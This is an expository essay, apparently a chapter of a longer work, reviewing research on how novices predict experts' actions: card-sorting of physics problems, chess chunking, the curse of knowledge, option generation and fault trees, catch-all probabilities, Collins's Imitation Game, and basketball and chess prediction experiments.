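It also depends on things that have nothing to do with physics. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 problems. They point out that two people can each have a pile of five problems called "conservation of energy" with few problems in common, and that comparing the names and sizes of piles would miss this. They therefore treated every two cards in the same pile as linked, and measured the distance between two people's arrangements as the number of links to add or remove to turn one into the other.

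The pattern that explained the most variation in these distances separated "stackers", who made a few large piles and often put a card in more than one, from "spreaders", who made many small piles. This pattern didn't separate professors from students at all, and the difference between experts and novices came second. Someone trying to predict how a particular professor would sort the cards might therefore learn more from seeing how she organizes her office than from taking another physics course. This matters less for predicting how she would solve a problem, since a stacker and a spreader may use the same equations.

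### How the choice of problems affects the result

Wolf and colleagues report that, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers, most attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail, and that the failures go unpublished. They also describe an earlier study in which Henry Veldhuis asked 94 introductory students, five students who were more advanced and 20 professors to sort four sets of problems. Two sets were ordinary collections of textbook problems, one of them an imitation of the 1981 set, and Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from them. He designed the other two so that each problem had one obvious object and one principle, with every combination of object and principle included. The professors sorted these problems by principle, as Chi and colleagues would have expected, but the students' sorting was more complicated than grouping by object.

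Steven Wolf examined this more systematically in his doctoral thesis, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012). He took the 50 problems that the professors and students had already sorted and compared how well different subsets told the two groups apart. A small subset could be enough if its problems were easy, came from many different chapters and required different solving procedures. Wolf says that a researcher has to "rig" the cards in these respects for the experiment to succeed.

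The difference between experts and novices is real, since statistical tests also distinguished the two groups on the full set of 50. But the size of the difference in one experiment can't be taken as its size in general. The same would be true of an experiment on prediction. Novices would look very bad at predicting if the researcher chose only problems in which the objects suggested one method and the principle another, and fairly good if both suggested the same method.

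A study by Shih-Yin Lin and Chandralekha Singh suggests why easy problems are needed to reveal expertise, even though hard ones might seem better suited. They asked 22 physics students and six professors to sort quantum mechanics problems, and three professors to rate the results. Wolf and colleagues report that the professors' sorting varied more than it had on introductory problems, and that the raters sometimes preferred someone else's categories to their own. When experts disagree like this, they are harder to tell apart from novices as a group, and a particular expert's approach is harder to predict.

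Researchers have also tried the task on AI. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) notes how difficult the 1981 result is to replicate, but uses the task as a reference point for GPT-5 Thinking, a model from OpenAI. The model received 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams in one batch, with the instruction to sort them by similarity of solution. Its sorting was "not novice-like", which is evidence that it can group problems by method when told to. The test didn't measure whether it could predict how a given physicist would solve one of them.

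### Chunks

Physicists notice features that students miss partly because they have met so many similar problems. This effect is easier to see in chess, because a researcher can show a master and a beginner the same board. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) reviews the early research, in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as novices and looked about as far ahead. But after seeing a position for five seconds, masters could remember it far better.

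In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this by proposing that players remember groups of pieces as single units, which they called chunks. They asked players to reconstruct positions from memory and treated a two-second pause as the boundary between chunks. In another task, the players copied a position from a second board they could see, and each glance back at it marked a new chunk. The masters' chunks contained three to six pieces, often in a familiar arrangement such as a castled king, while the novices' contained single pieces. Both groups remembered about the same number of chunks, so the masters remembered more of the board.

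Chase and Simon also tested positions with the pieces placed at random. The masters' advantage disappeared, which suggested that they relied on knowing the patterns and had no better memory in general. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996, in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, and found that stronger players usually keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on positions from real games. One explanation is that a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance. Most of the masters' advantage does depend on familiar patterns, but many accounts still overstate this by claiming that masters are no better than beginners with random positions.

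Experts in other fields also form chunks, often by function. Chi, Glaser and Rees describe a study in which skilled electronics technicians redrew circuit diagrams from memory. The technicians grouped the parts into amplifiers, filters and other working units, while novices were more likely to group parts that were close together on the page. A novice who hasn't noticed that a circuit contains an amplifier can hardly predict that the next step in a repair is to test it.

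That last inference goes beyond the evidence, because remembering a board is different from choosing a move. Chi, Glaser and Rees acknowledged in 1981 that nobody had yet explicitly connected experts' chunks to their skilled performance. Chunks are a plausible reason why a weaker player doesn't think of the master's move, but recall scores don't measure how often he would predict it.

### Working forward and backward

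Recognising a problem also affects the order of the steps someone takes to solve it. In the force method for the sliding block, a student who works backward and a physicist who works forward use the same three equations in nearly the opposite order. The student starts with the speed at the bottom, which he wants to find, and looks for an equation that contains it. He finds v² = 2 × acceleration × distance, but he knows neither the acceleration nor the distance, so he looks for equations that will give him those. The physicist starts with the quantities she is given. She works out the acceleration from the angle, then the length of the slope from its height, and finally the speed.

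Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon described experts as working forward in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (1980). Chi and colleagues think this follows from how experts categorise problems. Once an expert decides that a problem is about energy, she knows the equation will set the energy at one point equal to the energy at another. She can write it down before paying much attention to which quantity the question asks for. A novice without such a category has only the unknown quantity to guide him. One student in the "basic approach" study said he thought of formulas and kept "relating things through this chain".

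A student might correctly predict that a physicist will use forces but wrongly expect her to begin with an equation for the speed. If the only options were "forces" and "energy", his prediction would still be scored as a match.

Larkin and her colleagues studied how people solve problems, not how they predict other people's solutions. Working forward also isn't a sure sign of expertise. A student who has just finished twenty exercises on frictionless slopes may well work forward on the twenty-first, because by then he knows what to do with an angle and a height.

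### Teachers and pupils with computer simulations

Zeng and Tao (2026), in *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, studied how people investigate a problem when the text doesn't contain everything they need. They asked 12 science teachers and 12 pupils from a rural middle school in China to think aloud while they used simulations to answer questions about braking cars, unknown substances and soil. Two coders then classified each thought or action the participants reported.

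The teachers and pupils differed most in how they used the simulations. Blind exploration, or trying the controls without a clear purpose, made up 20% of the pupils' coded thoughts and 6% of the teachers'. Deliberate experiments made up 2% of the pupils' thoughts and 15% of the teachers'. The coders found 26 cases in which a teacher showed that they had grasped the information in the problem, and none in which a pupil did. One teacher, for example, began a question about soil for cacti by picking out the words about drainage and permeability. The teachers took 11 minutes on average and the pupils took 8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

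Zeng and Tao conclude that the pupils relied more on intuition, but some of their counts don't support this. The coders recorded 19 guesses from the teachers and five from the pupils, and guesses also made up a larger share of the teachers' thoughts. The teachers expressed confusion 30 times and the pupils four times. Perhaps people have to understand a problem fairly well before they notice what is confusing about it.

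The study is a poor test of specialised knowledge because its tasks were designed to require little of it. The teachers also had master's degrees and were much older than the pupils, so general education and age could explain some of the difference. For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about two graduates such as the historian and the engineer. It does suggest that a pupil who expected a teacher to play with the controls until something happened would usually have been wrong.

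### Asking people to sort as someone else would

One study came much closer to testing prediction, but it had more experienced people predict novices. Chandralekha Singh asked graduate teaching assistants to sort introductory physics problems twice, once as themselves and once as they thought their students would. Wolf and colleagues report that in the second sort, the assistants used better categories than the students did. The assistants knew their students were less expert, but didn't allow for it enough.

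This is direct evidence about prediction, because Singh could compare what the assistants expected with what students did. It also supports the assumption that how people see a problem influences what they expect of others. But the assistants knew both ways of sorting the cards and had once been beginners. An undergraduate asked to sort the cards as his professor would might know to look for something other than ramps and pulleys, but not know what to look for instead.

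## Why novices guess from their own knowledge and miss options

An undergraduate who has to sort cards as his professor would can ask how he would sort them if he were a professor, or he can ask what he knows about professors. The first approach is self-based prediction, which philosophers of mind call simulation. The forecaster works on the problem and assumes that the other person will do the same. The second is theory-based prediction, in which the forecaster applies a belief about how such people behave and may not work on the problem at all. The landlord who predicted the gauge from earlier visits used this second approach.

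People can also combine the two. The historian might decide that he would fill the crack, then remember that professionals are thorough and add some work on the footing.

People can use their own knowledge and goals to predict what someone else will do, without any information about that person. This works well when both people know and want the same things. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argues in *The Projective Way of Knowing* that people use their own knowledge to work out what someone else knows. He calls this "a generally useful heuristic", but adds that people often apply it uncritically and credit others with knowledge they don't have.

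People don't always start from their own knowledge when they judge what others know, though. In the three experiments in *Predicting others' knowledge*, they weighed whatever clues were available, and their own knowledge was only one of these. But a novice predicting an expert may have few other clues. If he has never watched an engineer inspect a house, he may have to rely on what he would do himself.

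### When the expert knows something the forecaster doesn't

If the historian asks himself what he would do in the structural engineer's job, he still answers with a historian's knowledge of walls, because he can't imagine knowing what she knows.

More careful reasoning may not help. Suppose a year has passed and the engineer's gauge readings have told her whether the ground is still moving. The historian hasn't seen the readings and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. He does know what each remedy would cost in the end, including any later damage. (These costs are made up.)

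| | Ground has settled | Ground is still moving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the crack | £1,000 | £30,000 | £15,500 |
| Tie the wall with steel rods | £6,000 | £22,000 | £14,000 |
| Underpin the house | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Without the readings, the historian's best choice would be the rods, which have the lowest average cost. But the engineer won't choose them, because filling is cheaper if the ground has settled and underpinning is cheaper if it hasn't. If he predicts that she will do what he would do, his match rate will be zero.

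He would do better to set his own choice aside and think about what she has learned. She will either fill the crack or underpin the house, so he can pick one and expect to be right half the time. He can work this out without knowing anything about soil, as long as he notices that she has information he lacks and knows which remedies she is choosing between.

### When the forecaster knows more

People also struggle to predict the judgement of someone who knows less than they do, because they find it hard to ignore their own knowledge. They expect the other person's judgement to be closer to theirs than it is. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) call this error the curse of knowledge. Earlier evidence for it came from psychology experiments in which people had little reason to try hard and never found out how accurate they were. Camerer and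 colleagues wanted to know whether money, feedback or trading in a market would remove the error.

Fifty-one students at the Wharton School first read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. They received $1 for every prediction within 10% of the truth. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added and were asked to guess the first group's average prediction, which they could do well only by ignoring the actual earnings.

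The researchers measured how far this number influenced each guess:

guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's average prediction)

A w of 0 means the student ignored the actual earnings, and a w of 1 means the student assumed that the first group knew them too. For example, the company Diamond Shamrock earned $3.66 a share in 1980. If the first group had predicted $3.46 on average, and an informed student guessed that they had predicted $3.56, the student moved halfway from the first group's prediction to the actual earnings, so w is 0.5.

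Diamond Shamrock also shows how the mistake might arise. The company had earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced that figure by about 30 cents but should matter less in 1980. A student who knows that the answer is $3.66 may think this remark makes it obvious, since $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67, but a student who doesn't know the answer sees the remark as one among many.

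Camerer and colleagues tested 32 MBA students at the University of Chicago individually and paid them for accurate guesses. On average, the students' guesses were too close to the actual earnings. Thirteen students learned the first group's true average after each guess, but they were no less biased than the other 19. They each made only eight guesses, which may be too few to learn from.

Trading reduced the bias more. Two groups of nine Wharton students bought and sold certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone who overestimated it risked paying too much. The traders were about half as biased as the students who worked alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders made slightly more of the bids and offers, which may have led the others towards the right price.

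Another 31 Chicago students guessed the first group's average without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no systematic error. They resembled the people they were predicting and had read the same reports, so they could have guessed well by asking themselves what they would have predicted.

### Experts who predict how long beginners will take

In 1999, Pamela Hinds studied people's estimates of how long a beginner would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. Her study is closer to the situation of an expert and a novice, since expertise takes longer to acquire than one earnings figure. According to a summary for course designers by OpenSesame, which sells online courses, experts underestimated how long beginners would take, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated.

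Hinds tried to correct this by asking experts to remember how they had learned the task and by giving them a list of difficulties that beginners often have, but neither helped. The experts divided the task into the same number of steps as the beginners did, but they misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. They seem to have understood fairly well what a beginner would have to do, but not how long it would take.

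Telling people to avoid the curse of knowledge doesn't seem to reduce it either (Pohl and Hell, 1996). It may persist because people can't suppress what they know while they think about someone who doesn't know it. Another explanation is that a familiar answer comes to mind easily, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the answer is widely known.

*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates worse, apparently because they lost useful clues about which questions were hard, not because they relied too much on their own experience. For example, someone who has just failed to answer a question has good reason to think others will fail too, but loses that clue after learning the answer.

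The size of the effect depends on the task. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reports that when adults know how an event turned out, they can find it harder to judge what another person believes about it. According to the encyclopedia article *Curse of knowledge*, later research with large samples found that the effect was less than half as large as first reported, perhaps too small to matter much in daily life. The article also describes an experiment in which people who heard a background story about a graph noticed the part that matched the story, and expected others to notice it too, even those who hadn't heard the story. An engineer might similarly expect anyone to notice the ash tree.

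Knowing a subject can also help teachers predict where students might go wrong, even if it leads them to overestimate how well students will do. In 1998, van Driel, Verloop and de Vos reported that instructors who teach an unfamiliar topic struggle to anticipate their students' problems and misconceptions.

### Why the two mistakes are different

The students who knew the actual earnings had read the same reports as the first group, so they only needed to ignore the extra number to predict that group. An engineer predicting a historian is in a similar position, because she probably knows most of what he knows about cracked walls. But the historian doesn't have the engineer's knowledge, so he can't predict her by ignoring something he knows.

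Probability theory makes the difference more precise. Camerer and colleagues use the law of iterated expectations, which concerns forecasts of other people's forecasts. Let X be the quantity that both people are forecasting, I₀ what the less informed person knows, and I₁ what the better informed person knows, which includes all of I₀. If both of them reason perfectly, the better informed person's forecast of the other's forecast is:

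E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

The left side of the equation is the forecast that the better informed person expects the other person to make, and the right side is his actual forecast. The two are equal, so she can predict his forecast exactly. The curse of knowledge is a failure to predict it correctly.

The same law also covers a less informed person who predicts a better informed one:

E[E(X | I₁) | I₀] = E(X | I₀)

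A less informed person should expect the expert's forecast to equal his own on average, but the two may differ in every case. Suppose the historian thinks there is a two in three chance that the ground has settled, in which case the crack won't widen next year, and a one in three chance that it will widen by 3 millimetres. His forecast is 1 millimetre (⅔ × 0 plus ⅓ × 3). The engineer has seen the readings, so she will say either 0 or 3. If he predicts that she will say 1, he will be wrong every time, even though his errors will average out to zero.

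So the better informed person's mistake is a bias that she could in principle correct by ignoring what she knows. A less informed person may predict badly even without bias, and can improve only by learning more. Real novices are often both ignorant and biased, as the historian would be if he wrongly believed that old houses never move.

The curse of knowledge can therefore explain only indirectly, if at all, why the historian failed to predict the gauge. Camerer and colleagues point out that it makes people think their expertise is more widely shared than it is, so they see less need to pass it on. An engineer who thinks everybody knows about trees and clay soil won't mention them, so her neighbours will have less information for predicting what she'll do.

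### Options that don't come to mind

When the historian had the table of costs, he knew which remedies the engineer was choosing between. But when he first looked at the crack, he hadn't thought of measuring it. Someone who has never thought of an option can't predict it by asking what he would do himself, or by using a theory about engineers that doesn't mention it.

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Charles Gettys led a three-year research programme for the US Office of Naval Research on how people think of possible actions and outcomes before they make a decision. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* is his report on the whole programme. Researchers often study how people choose from a list of options, but in life people usually have to come up with the options themselves. Gettys and his colleagues called this "act generation", and one of the problems they set was how to relieve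 a parking shortage.

To measure what someone has missed, a researcher needs a better list of options than one person is likely to produce. Researchers can pool everyone's suggestions, ask judges which are worth considering, and count how many of these each person left out. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* summarizes several earlier studies of realistic problems, in which college students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. In one of these studies, students who were offered substantial amounts of money for good performance produced neither more suggestions nor better ones.

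The payments didn't help, which suggests that the students weren't simply being lazy. They could have missed an option because they didn't connect what they knew with the problem, or because they had never heard of the option. The historian knew that drains leak and that water softens soil, but he didn't connect either fact with the crack. A hint such as "think about what is under the wall" might have been enough. But he had never heard of a crack gauge, and no hint about the ground would have made him think of one.

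To find out how much of novices' poor prediction comes from lacking knowledge and how much from failing to use it, a researcher could give three groups the same test. One group would write down predictions without help, another would get hints, and a third would choose from a full list of options. If hints raised scores nearly as much as the list did, the novices would mostly have failed to use what they knew. If only the list helped, they would mostly have lacked the knowledge. Results from the list alone would overstate how well novices predict experts in ordinary life, where they have no list.

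Missing options are also hard to notice. If the historian writes down three things the engineer might do, he can't tell how many others he has missed, because he can't check his list against what he doesn't know. The same ignorance may stop him from recognising that someone else's list is better.

The students in these studies were looking for their own solutions, not predicting an expert's, so the evidence applies most clearly to self-based prediction.

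### Causes missing from a fault tree

A forecaster who knows that his list is incomplete can allow for this by reserving some probability for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. The trees in the study covered the reasons a car might fail to start. One full version had seven main branches, including the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems", with more specific causes under each.

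In one comparison, mechanics who saw the full tree imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree missing three main branches. The cars could still fail in all the same ways, so cases from the missing branches should have gone under "all other problems".

Suppose mechanics with the full tree put 10 cases under "all other problems" and 40 under the three branches missing from the shorter tree. Mechanics with the shorter tree should put about 50 under "all other problems". If they put only 20 there, they have spread the other 30 over the branches they can see, and will overestimate how common those causes are.

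*Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of the tree. Adding more detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference to their judgements. But when the researchers split one branch into two, people thought it was more important, even though the two branches together covered the same causes.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three explanations for why people don't transfer the full probability of a fault tree's missing branches to "all other". People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong under "all other", or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and, separately, asked people to list causes themselves.

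These explanations matter for predicting experts. If people trust a list because somebody else wrote it, the historian may be less confident in a list he wrote himself. If people are unsure what "all other" covers, they may put a case under the nearest named branch, and a researcher could reduce the problem by defining the branches better. But if the missing causes don't come to mind, the historian will probably leave causes out of his own list too, and better definitions won't help him much.

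The novice may do even worse than the mechanics, because he has never known some of the options missing from his list, while they surely knew about any ordinary fault the researchers had removed and could have remembered it. But he knows he isn't an engineer, so he might reserve more probability for surprises than a mechanic would. The fault-tree studies can't settle whether he would do worse.

### How much to reserve for everything else

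Suppose a forecaster lists the strategies he thinks experts might use, assigns them a combined probability of 90%, and leaves 10% for anything else. In 20 past cases, experts used a listed strategy 12 times and something else 8 times. His list covered only 60% of these cases, so he should have left about 40% for anything else.

The logarithmic penalty shows what this costs him. If the expert uses a listed strategy, his penalty for this part of the forecast is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If she does something else, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If future cases resemble the past ones, his expected penalty is:

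0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 2.30 ≈ 0.98

With a catch-all of 40%, it would be:

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67

Someone who knew nothing about how good the list is and gave "listed" and "not listed" 50% each would have a penalty of 0.69, which is lower than the penalty for the forecaster with the 10% catch-all.

| Listed strategies | Catch-all | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.98 |
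| 80% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.87 |

In this example, reserving too little brings a higher penalty than reserving too much by the same amount. A catch-all of 10% has a higher penalty than one of 70%, though both are 30 points from the correct 40%. A forecaster who is nearly certain that his list is complete does far worse than either.

The larger catch-all also has a drawback, because the forecaster has to take the probability from the strategies he listed. If he reduces them all in proportion, a strategy that had 45% falls to 30%. His penalty then rises by about 0.41 when an expert uses a listed strategy and falls by about 1.39 when she uses an unlisted one. Experts use unlisted strategies in 40% of cases, so his penalty falls by 0.31 on average. This is true however he first divided the probability among the listed strategies, as long as he keeps their proportions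 the same.

Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of how large the catch-all should be. With 8 surprises out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 22% to 61%, but even 22% is more than twice what the forecaster reserved. He also has to write his list before he looks at the 20 cases, or he will add the gauge to it and underestimate the catch-all he needs.

A catch-all also lets a forecaster score well while saying very little. A forecaster who lists nothing and puts 100% on "something else" will always be right. Researchers can prevent this by giving every forecaster the same list, or by scoring the catch-all separately from named strategies. If a forecaster's top choice was "something else" and the expert does something unexpected, researchers shouldn't count that as a match, because the forecaster hasn't predicted what the expert would do.

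The fault-tree results suggest one way to help people reserve enough probability for options they haven't thought of. People judged a branch more important when it was split in two, so a forecaster might give more total weight to "another kind of test" and "another kind of repair" than to a single line for everything else. Splitting the line could also make people reserve too much, so someone would need to compare the forecasts with what experts do. Even with the right catch-all, the historian would only know how often to expect a surprise. To move some of that 40% to "fix a gauge across the crack", he would have to find out that engineers do this.

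## Learning to predict experts without gaining their skill

The landlord who had watched engineers at four cracked houses could predict that an engineer would use a gauge, without knowing how to read one. If real people can do this, a novice could learn to predict what experts do with far less effort than learning to do it himself. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in studies of conversation, basketball and chess. The results depend on how people got to know the experts and what they had to predict.

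### Passing as a member of a group

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, use a test they call the Imitation Game. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, a member of the group who answers honestly and an outsider who pretends to be one. The judge then says which is which. If judges do no better than guessing, the pretenders have learned to talk like members of the group.

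Collins and Evans call this ability interactional expertise, fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. It takes more than memorising facts, because a fluent speaker also senses which questions matter and which answers would sound odd. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that people can learn to understand a practice from conversation alone, but can't learn to do it that way.

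Their first tests of the idea involved colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour since childhood, and Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges couldn't tell them from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about it. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference note, is rare, so most people who lack it have heard little talk about what it is like. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) concludes that judges can distinguish practitioners from outsiders only if the outsiders aren't thoroughly used to the group's language.

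A later game with blind and sighted people fits this pattern. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, probably because they had listened to sighted people all their lives. The historian has the same disadvantage as the sighted people, because he has hardly ever heard engineers talk about cracks, while the engineer has heard householders talk about them for fifteen years.

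Collins also took the test, posing as a physicist, and passed. He had spent nearly a decade among scientists who try to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. The conditions helped him because the organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones such as who had supervised his PhD, and an editor removed obvious signs of style before a panel judged the substance of the answers. His success shows that an outsider can reach this level, but it doesn't show how many would.

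It also took a lot of time and effort. Collins (2016) says in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that for ten years he went to most of the field's conferences around the world and emailed its members continually. Someone who only wanted to predict physicists might have learned a branch of physics in that time.

### Working out what to say next

In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, about whether Barish knew enough to build detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

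Collins later annotated the transcript, and at this point he challenges readers to work out what he said next. He tells them that if they can't, they have less interactional expertise than he does, even if his clear explanations have made them feel they know as much.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends laser light back through the instrument to strengthen the beam. It hadn't, but the large detectors would. He then asked whether some noise might depend on power recycling, in which case the prototype could not have revealed it. Barish agreed that it might, but he called this "technical noise", which takes hard work to remove but doesn't threaten the design.

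Each step is easy to follow afterwards, but Barish doesn't mention power recycling in the argument, just as nothing about the crack suggested a gauge. These examples are close to a test of action prediction, and would be a good one if someone had collected and scored readers' guesses.

Collins's fluency had limits too. He later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and got into another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans describe the attempt as "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

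### Why a convincing answer may be a poor prediction

A pretender in the Imitation Game needs an answer that some member of the group might give, while a forecaster needs to know what a particular expert will do. Suppose half of all engineers would start with a gauge and half would dig a small pit to look at the foundations. A pretender could mention either and sound like an engineer, but a forecaster who named either one would be wrong half the time.

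The judge's questions also help the pretender. If a judge asks, "How would you check the drains?", the historian learns that drains matter. He gets no such hint when he stands in front of the wall. But a pretender also has to produce his own answer, which is harder than choosing one from a list. For both reasons, a success rate in the Imitation Game can't be converted into a match rate.

Some philosophers doubt that talk can give as much understanding as Collins claims. Selinger and Mix (2004) argue in *On interactional expertise* that he misunderstands how knowledge depends on having a body. The wider dispute includes the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins thought her case showed that people can understand activities they have never taken part in. Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus replied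 that she still had a body with a front and a back, which gave her some of the relevant experience. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account isn't a reliable source on this point, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

### Describing how a blind person crosses a street

Blind pedestrians have years of practice at crossing streets without seeing the traffic. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing at traffic lights and to say aloud what they would notice and decide. Each person did this once as themselves and once as a member of the other group. When sighted participants answered as a blind person, they were describing how they imagined an expert would cross.

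One sighted participant, pretending to be blind, planned to listen for the direction of the traffic, find the button, and, if the signal was already beeping, wait for the next one. A blind participant also listened to the traffic and looked for the button, but would adjust their pace on the way to the crossing to arrive with as much time as possible, and would use the kerb to line up with the far side. They also wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight ahead, because those cars would block any turning left.

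The sighted participant knew that the sound of traffic mattered but never mentioned using moving cars as a shield. This is only one pair of descriptions, and Arsal and colleagues didn't count how many of the blind participants' steps the sighted participants named. Such a count would have come close to a match rate. The sighted participants' imitations probably left out a good deal, since they averaged 184 words, while the blind participants' genuine descriptions averaged 338.

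Instead, Arsal and colleagues asked judges to decide whether each description was genuine. Besides blind judges and sighted judges who had little contact with blind people, they recruited 39 orientation-and-mobility specialists. These sighted professionals work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people and had an average of 13 years of experience.

The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called d′, which is 0 for someone who is only guessing. If half the descriptions are genuine and a judge doesn't lean towards either answer, it converts into a percentage:

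share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

| Judges | d′ for descriptions of crossing while blind | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people (46) | 0.94 | 68% |
| Mobility specialists (39) | 0.68 | 63% |
| Other sighted people (136) | 0.44 | 59% |

The specialists did better than the other sighted judges but worse than the blind judges, as expected if contact with blind people had taught them something. But their lead over the other sighted judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), so the evidence is weaker than the article's conclusion that immersion can provide such knowledge. Even the blind judges would have been wrong about a third of the time, which left little room for the specialists to do well.

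Arsal and colleagues also expected that blind people could pass as sighted. Blind judges couldn't reliably identify those who were pretending, but sighted judges could, with a d′ of 0.67. The blind participants had listened to sighted people all their lives, but apparently that wasn't enough for them to give a convincing description of a task that people usually do without talking about it.

### Watching basketball and playing it

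Conversation may be a poor way to learn about fast movements, and watching should be better. To test this, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, compared ten professional players, ten novices, and ten people who watched as much basketball as the players but didn't play it. The watchers were five coaches and five sports journalists.

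Everyone watched films of free throws, each of which stopped at one of ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after the start. The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds. Participants pressed a key to say that the shot would go in, that it would miss, or that they didn't know. Half of the shots went in.

| | Players | Coaches and journalists | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
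| Wrong | 3.8% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| "I don't know" | 29.5% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Share correct when they made a prediction | 95% | 72% | 80% |

The players were already more accurate than the novices before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they must have been reading the shooter's body. The coaches and journalists got about as many right as the novices. They made more predictions, but a larger share of these were wrong. The difference in wrong answers could be due to chance, but there is no sign that years of watching had made the coaches and journalists any better than the novices. If everyone had guessed instead of saying "I don't know", and half of these guesses had been right, the players would have scored 81%, the coaches and journalists 63% and the novices 65%.

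In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly the hand and forearm muscles responded. In both the players and the watchers, the muscles responded more when they watched basketball shots than when they watched football kicks. Only the players' muscles showed a distinct response to shots that were going to miss, and only at particular moments. The researchers think that players predict a shot partly by simulating it in their own motor system. Since people weren't randomly assigned to play or watch, it's also possible that those who read movement well are more likely to become professionals.

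This was outcome prediction, because the shooters were always trying to score and the only question was whether they would. A coach who can't tell from a shooter's wrist that a shot will miss might still be very good at predicting which player will take it. The result is strong evidence that some clues are hard to learn without practising the skill, but those clues last less than a second. It may not apply to the historian, who can see everything the engineer does during an hour-long inspection.

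### Predicting a chess program's moves

De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007), in *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding*, examined whether people learn a skill by practising prediction. Forty-five psychology students who had never played chess learned the basic rules, then studied an endgame in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. White can always force checkmate, but someone who knows only the rules won't know how.

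Over two sessions, the students watched a grandmaster-level computer program win ten of these endgames as White. One group only observed. Another predicted each of White's moves before seeing it. A third group predicted each move, explained why the program would make it, and explained the difference whenever their prediction was wrong. The researchers gave all three groups about the same amount of time per move. In a third session, every student played White in five endgames against the program.

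De Bruin (2006), in *Fostering expert learning strategies in novices*, her doctoral thesis, gives the detailed results:

| | Observed | Predicted | Predicted and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | none made | 58.6% | 66.1% |
| Average checkmates in five games | 1.33 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

Students who had only predicted did no better in the test than students who had only observed. Those who had also explained the moves won far more often and had made better predictions too. The students who only predicted didn't get better at predicting with practice either. They were right 59.3% of the time in the first session and 57.9% in the second.

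This group named a correct move 58.6% of the time but won only 17% of its games. The gap may exaggerate how well it could predict, because the scoring was generous. Any move as good as the program's counted as correct, and in one position four different rook moves qualified. The thesis doesn't report how often a random legal move would have counted, so it is hard to say how impressive 58.6% is.

Predicting was also easier than playing because the program corrected the students' mistakes. If a student predicted a bad move, the program played a good one, so the next prediction began from a sound position. A bad move that a student played in the test stayed on the board. Mistakes also go uncorrected when someone predicts a whole solution strategy instead of one step at a time. If each prediction has a 58.6% chance of being right, regardless of the others, the chance of getting six in a row is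 about 4%.

The students who explained the moves improved at both prediction and play, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn one without the other. Knowing why White brings its king closer helps a student both predict the move and make it. A landlord who has noticed that engineers use gauges will correctly predict that an engineer will use one, until they inspect a house where the engineer has no reason to.

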